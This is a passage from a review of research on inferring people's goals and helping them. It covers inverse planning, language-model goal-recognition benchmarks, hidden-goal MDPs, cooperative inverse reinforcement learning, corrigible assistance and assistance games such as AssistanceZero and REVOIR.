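In a small pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The method's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that models noise in the actions. In one case, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, and people inferred that it wanted the blue gem. The noisy-action method still favoured the yellow one because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly ordinary mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on paths that five people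 produced. With three quarters of a path visible, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze, which has three goals, and 73% of the time in a block-words task with five.

Later researchers have added other human limits and more realistic surroundings. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) inferred which objects an agent tends to overlook, though they tested this on artificial drivers in recorded traffic scenes, not on people. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined a planner with a physics simulator to interpret animations of two shapes that push objects, help each other or get in each other's way. Their program starts with a guess at the two agents' goals, relationship and strengths, simulates what would happen, and compares the result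 with the animation.

People picked the right goal from 36 possibilities 78% of the time. The program's probabilities correlated with people's goal judgements at 0.82. The correlations for a trained neural network, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of the program without physics were all below 0.6. The program did worst when two agents fought over one object, with 59% accuracy against 76% for people. It also needs many simulations for each judgement, and Ying and colleagues doubt that people form quick impressions that way.

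All these systems still need someone to write down the possible goals and how the world works, a limitation that *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) singles out. Language models can do some of this work. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, and a second step compares the predictions with what the person did. This is still inverse planning, with the language model in place of the planner. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically chooses what to include in the model of the agent, such as the agent's beliefs. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a short computer program that describes what the agent is trying to do, instead of using a fixed list of goals.

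### Language models against landmarks

A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole problem and ask for the goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no worked examples and no special training.

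They compared the models with a recogniser based on landmarks. A landmark for a goal is a fact or action that every plan for the goal must include. For example, anyone making a pasta dish from Kautz's cooking library must boil the noodles. The recogniser in this test uses actions and scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have appeared:

```
score(G)  =  observed landmarks of G / all landmarks of G
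```

The program returns the goal with the highest score, or several if they tie. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a fast approximation finds many of them, and the program needs to run it only once per problem. It took between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds per problem on average.

The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with dock robots. The number of candidate goals averaged 2 on the campus, about 7 in the two transport domains and 20 in the blocks domain. Each model received a formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals, and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. It had to give every goal a probability and name the most likely one, with ties allowed. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named. Across all four domains, accuracy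 was as follows:

| Actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS appears to beat the landmark method when few actions have been observed, but this is partly because it selects more goals. Given a tenth of the actions in the blocks domain, it selected an average of 6.6 of the 20 goals, while the landmark method selected only 1.3. GPT-OSS's selection included the right goal 63% of the time, compared with about a third for the same number of goals chosen at random. Similarly, GPT-4o scored 100% in the campus domain at every level of observation, but with a tenth of the actions it usually selected both possible goals.

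Gusmão and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that GPT-4o relies on its prior expectations about the domain and does not integrate new evidence. In the blocks domain, GPT-4o named 5.3 goals on average after seeing a tenth of the actions, and was right 43% of the time. After seeing all of them, it named only 2.0 and was right 41% of the time. In between, its accuracy fell to between 30% and 34%. Being right almost as often with far fewer guesses is an improvement, but a recogniser that has seen every action in a plan should do far better than 41%.

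The models' explanations suggest why they differ. GPT-OSS often worked out which facts would hold after the observed actions, then checked each goal against those facts. This works better when more actions are visible. When many were missing, the model sometimes mistook an intermediate state for the final one. GPT-4o tended to focus on the blocks mentioned in the actions, and its explanations often contradicted its scores. GPT-5.4 reasoned sensibly about missing steps but settled on an answer too early, and in one problem it described the final stack of blocks wrongly despite having every action. Qwen often returned nothing. It sometimes declared the sequence of actions impossible, which is understandable because it was not told that steps might be missing.

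These explanations are weak evidence about how the models reached their answers, because Gusmão and colleagues prompted the models to give their scores before explaining them. They chose this order so that a model's explanation could not influence its scores. But GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, against about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4, and most of its tokens were probably reasoning before the answer. The test may therefore have measured how much the models reasoned before answering as well as how well they use evidence. Generating more tokens is not enough to do well, though, since Qwen generated even more than GPT-OSS.

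Other work also suggests that keeping track of the situation is a large part of the difficulty. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that makes a language model keep an explicit record of the state of the world and checks that record. The system brought the model's accuracy close to the human level on 600 questions about the beliefs and goals of people in household scenes.

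*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) reports that the standard test datasets reflect the biases of the planner that produced their plans. When tested on several different plans for each goal, the leading recogniser became much less reliable if it observed only a small share of the agent's actions.

### Naming a goal without a list

Picking a person's goal from a list is easier than stating it without options. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* tests models on recordings from wearable devices. On multiple-choice questions, people scored 93% and the best model about 84%. When the models had to state the goal without options, larger models did better than smaller ones, but none was close to practical use.

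Sikes and Sreedharan published a harder test in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026). In its planning problems, a person has told a robot only some of their goals and has mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. The test gives a language model the plan the person expects the robot to follow, the actual starting situation, the person's version of it, and the goals the robot already has. The model must name every goal without a list of candidates, and a single missing or extra goal makes the answer wrong.

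The strongest of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden items in a domain about planetary rovers, but only 52% of its answers there were completely right. In the other four domains the figure was between 12% and 39%. These percentages cover only the problems it finished, about two thirds of them in the rover domain.

None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to. Sikes and Sreedharan told them to ask, and gave a separate language model the goals so that it could answer. The results were mixed. Google's Gemma went from 13% to 42% completely correct in the blocks domain, while Qwen fell from 52% to 37% in the rover domain. On average, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person did not have rose from 11% to 36%. Even the gains are hard to interpret, because the model that played the person often just listed the goals, and sometimes got them wrong.

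## Inferring goals in order to help, 2000 to 2026

A program that only recognises goals can output a ranked list of them, but one that helps must also choose an action, which it can sometimes do without knowing the goal. If a cook is making either bread or a cake, an assistant can fetch the flour straight away, since both need it. If the next step is to set the oven and the two need different temperatures, the assistant may do better to wait or ask.

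### From a goal to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, so it can represent trade-offs as well as goals. A plan recogniser might pick "the airport" from a list of a driver's possible destinations, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could also try to infer how many extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid a toll.

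An agent's goal is more ambiguous without a list of possible goals. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviour optimal. Early inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods therefore needed a rule for choosing among reward functions, such as preferring the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods mostly assumed noisy rationality instead.

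### Helping when the goal is hidden

IRL infers what an agent values but doesn't specify how to act on that information. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) proposed a model that covers both the inference and the action. A longer article with the same title (Fern and colleagues, 2014) named it the hidden-goal MDP. An agent picks a goal from a finite set and acts towards it. An assistant sees the state of the world and everything the agent does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to keep the agent's total cost low.

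The assistant starts by assuming that the agent is noisily rational, and adjusts this model as it observes more behaviour. After each of the agent's actions it updates the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

```
expected cost of a  =  sum over goals g of  P(g | O) × cost(a, g)
```

Here cost(a, g) is the cost of taking action a and then giving the best possible help towards g. The rule assumes the goal will become known right after this step, so it gives no credit to an action that only helps reveal the goal. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the best choice is often to do nothing.

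Fern and colleagues tested such assistants on 12 graduate students in two computer games. In one, the player crossed a grid to fetch a resource such as wood or gold and had to open a door at every step, unless the assistant had already opened the right one. Two versions of the assistant reduced the player's actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, players cooked one of eight dishes, and the savings were 64% and 54%. The baseline for these figures was a perfect player working alone, so they probably understate the benefit.

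In a third test, a simulated user worked through 810 recorded requests to open or save files in 226 folders. With an existing program that suggested three folders, the user needed an average of 1.37 clicks per request. The new assistant reduced this to 1.23, partly because it made new suggestions when the user ignored the first ones.

Finding the best possible help is hard in general. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Such problems are among the hardest solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is always fast. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game in which each clause is a possible goal, the agent sets some of the variables at random, and the assistant sets the others. The assistant can guarantee success only if the formula is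 true.

Unlike in most real tasks, the agent's actions in this game reveal nothing about its goal until it is too late. Fern and colleagues therefore also studied an easier case, where the agent is competent, accepts any useful offer, and loses nothing by refusing a useless one. The simple rule of offering the action that suits the most probable set of goals then works well. Each refusal rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the number of wrong offers grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. With 226 equally likely folders, the rule would average fewer than eight wrong offers.

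The closed-world assumption remains, since a designer still has to list the goals. The model also assumes that the agent ignores what the assistant believes, as in keyhole recognition.

### A person who teaches

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues dropped that last assumption. They saw two problems with having a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward function, and act on it. First, a robot that adopted a person's taste for coffee would want coffee itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward. The harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person behaves efficiently, and efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Someone making coffee as quickly as possible does not stop to show where the spare supplies are.

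Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions, and the human's preferences, written θ. The human knows θ, but the robot begins with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Researchers now usually call this setup an assistance game.

In most games with private information, a player may need to remember everything that has happened. In CIRL, θ is the only private information, so the robot can summarise the whole history in its current belief about θ, which is a sufficient statistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on this belief and the state of the world. Computing such a pair is still hard, and the result assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance.

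An example shows why the human gains by teaching the robot. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot using IRL would then infer that θ is somewhere above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. At 0.75, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it would make 90 paperclips. But at the true θ these are worth only 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot does the same:

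| Human makes | Robot makes | Human's items | Robot's items | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 1.04 | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2 later. The IRL robot wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but this leads it to the best action. In general, making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ and making one of each leads to 51, so the human should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

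This turns keyhole recognition into intended recognition, since the human now chooses an action partly for what the robot will infer from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot did better after instructive demonstrations than after efficient ones, in tests on a grid with simulated humans and 500 random reward functions.

A robot that cannot recognise teaching may also be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2.

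If the person places a block at the side, the robot reasons that this is the only good move for A and one of two good moves for B. The probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person places a block on top, the robot infers B and puts the last block at the side. In both cases the robot builds B, although the person wants A.

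Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative robot assumes that the person has considered how a simpler robot would interpret each move. A person who wanted B would put a block on top to make B obvious, since both moves are equally good for B. The robot therefore infers A from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has a move that identifies it and serves it as well as any other move. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, and they did not test it on people.

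### Is plan recognition an ancestor?

Assistance games resemble plan recognition, but this does not prove that one came from the other. The clearest evidence of influence is in Fern and colleagues' 2014 article, which describes their work as related to plan recognition and as placing plan recognition in a setting with costs and rewards. They cite Charniak and Goldman's work on stories, Pynadath and Wellman's grammars, and a statistical goal recogniser by Blaylock and Allen, but not Kautz and Allen's 1986 paper or Ng and Russell.

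The link to CIRL is weaker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the hidden-goal MDP a special case of their game, in which θ stands for a goal state, but they cite no work from the plan-recognition literature. They compare CIRL with IRL, with research on optimal teaching, and with economists' models of employers and employees. IRL is the clearest influence, since Russell co-wrote both papers. Citations therefore connect probabilistic plan recognition to CIRL through Fern and colleagues, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues only compare CIRL with the hidden-goal MDP, which does not show that CIRL grew out of it.

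The two traditions also overlap in their citations and authors. Baker and colleagues' 2009 study of inverse planning cites Kautz and Allen as well as Ng and Russell. Tan Zhi-Xuan worked on both the 2020 model of short-sighted planners and a 2026 assistant based on assistance games, described below.

Much of the resemblance comes from shared mathematics. Fern and colleagues' initial model of the agent, Baker and colleagues' model of the moving dot, and many IRL methods all assume noisy rationality, and all can use Bayes' rule to reason backwards from actions to goals or rewards. Researchers could have taken both ideas from statistics or economics without reading about plan recognition. So plan recognition can fairly be called a precursor of the hidden-goal MDP, but for CIRL the evidence supports only the looser claim that plan recognition researchers worked on part of the same problem earlier.

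### Telling values from mistakes

All these methods need a model of how people fall short of their goals. In the gem maze from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 study, two observers favoured different gems after the same moves because one expected random slips and the other expected short-sighted planning. An assistant with the wrong model of these mistakes could help someone towards something they do not want.

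One might hope that enough data would reveal the right model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot do so by itself. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Even an observer who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot recover the two parts, because very different pairs produce the same behaviour:

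| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores rewards and does what the person does | 0 everywhere |

The person is perfectly rational in the first row and perfectly perverse in the second. If nothing rules out such pairs, then whatever an assistant does, its result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

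When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that preferring the simplest pair does not help. Any pair must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Given that behaviour, a few more lines of code produce any pair in the table, so these pairs are about as simple as possible. Reversing both parts of a realistic pair also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

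The realistic pair is probably longer than those in the table, because it has to describe human biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and state it as a conjecture. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since any pair could have the shortest description in a contrived one.

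They answer that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People routinely judge one another irrational and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Perhaps a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

Plan recognisers already make strong assumptions of this kind. Their lists of possible goals exclude "doing exactly what I just did", and those that use cost-based planners assume that people are not trying to fail. The theorem therefore does not rule out inferring which room someone is walking to. It matters more for an assistant meant to learn a person's values in general. Asking people what they want helps, but their answers are behaviour too, and an assistant can learn from them only if it assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

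Another option is to give people known goals and study how they pursue them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a version of the building game Minecraft. Five people built houses from a blueprint over 18 sessions, and the researchers compared several models of human behaviour with what people did. A model trained only to maximise reward completed 99% of a house in ten minutes, whereas people completed 80%. One trained only to imitate people completed 41%, because its small errors built up. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 75% and predicted people's individual moves fairly well. The method depends on assigning people their goals, so it can't be used to study how people depart from their own values.

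### Assistance games at a larger scale

Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, while Laidlaw and colleagues' game has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Only the human can see the plan of a house, but both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks. A correct block earns one point and a wrong one loses one.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, a separate search through possible futures uses these predictions to choose actions. With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained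 to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241.

Real participants then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed similar ones.

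Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots, which uses people's ratings of their responses. They did not test RLHF in Minecraft because it is hard to rate a single action, such as one step to the left. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work with a vast number of goals, but not that they work better than RLHF.

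Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied what a human and an assistant can learn if they start without a shared language. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players that, over many rounds, achieve an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would achieve. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed method too, which real users are unlikely to do.

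Other researchers have applied assistance games to language models. As Sikes and Sreedharan found, models that were missing some of a person's goals did not ask about them unless told to. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that works out whether asking is worthwhile. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and estimates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and what the assistant would do after each. The assistant asks only if:

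```
expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering
    >  value of acting now
```

The question that would reduce an assistant's uncertainty most is not always the most useful one to ask. If the assistant will fetch flour whether the person is making bread or a cake, asking which one has no value yet, because the answer would not change what the assistant does next.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given some users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users'. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

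In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR needed less clarification overall when users could correct its answers afterwards, because a correction also provides information. The other methods needed more. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem for GPT-5.4-mini, an ordinary language model, which sought very little clarification at its higher reasoning settings. Language models played the users in all these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but REVOIR has not yet been tested with real users.
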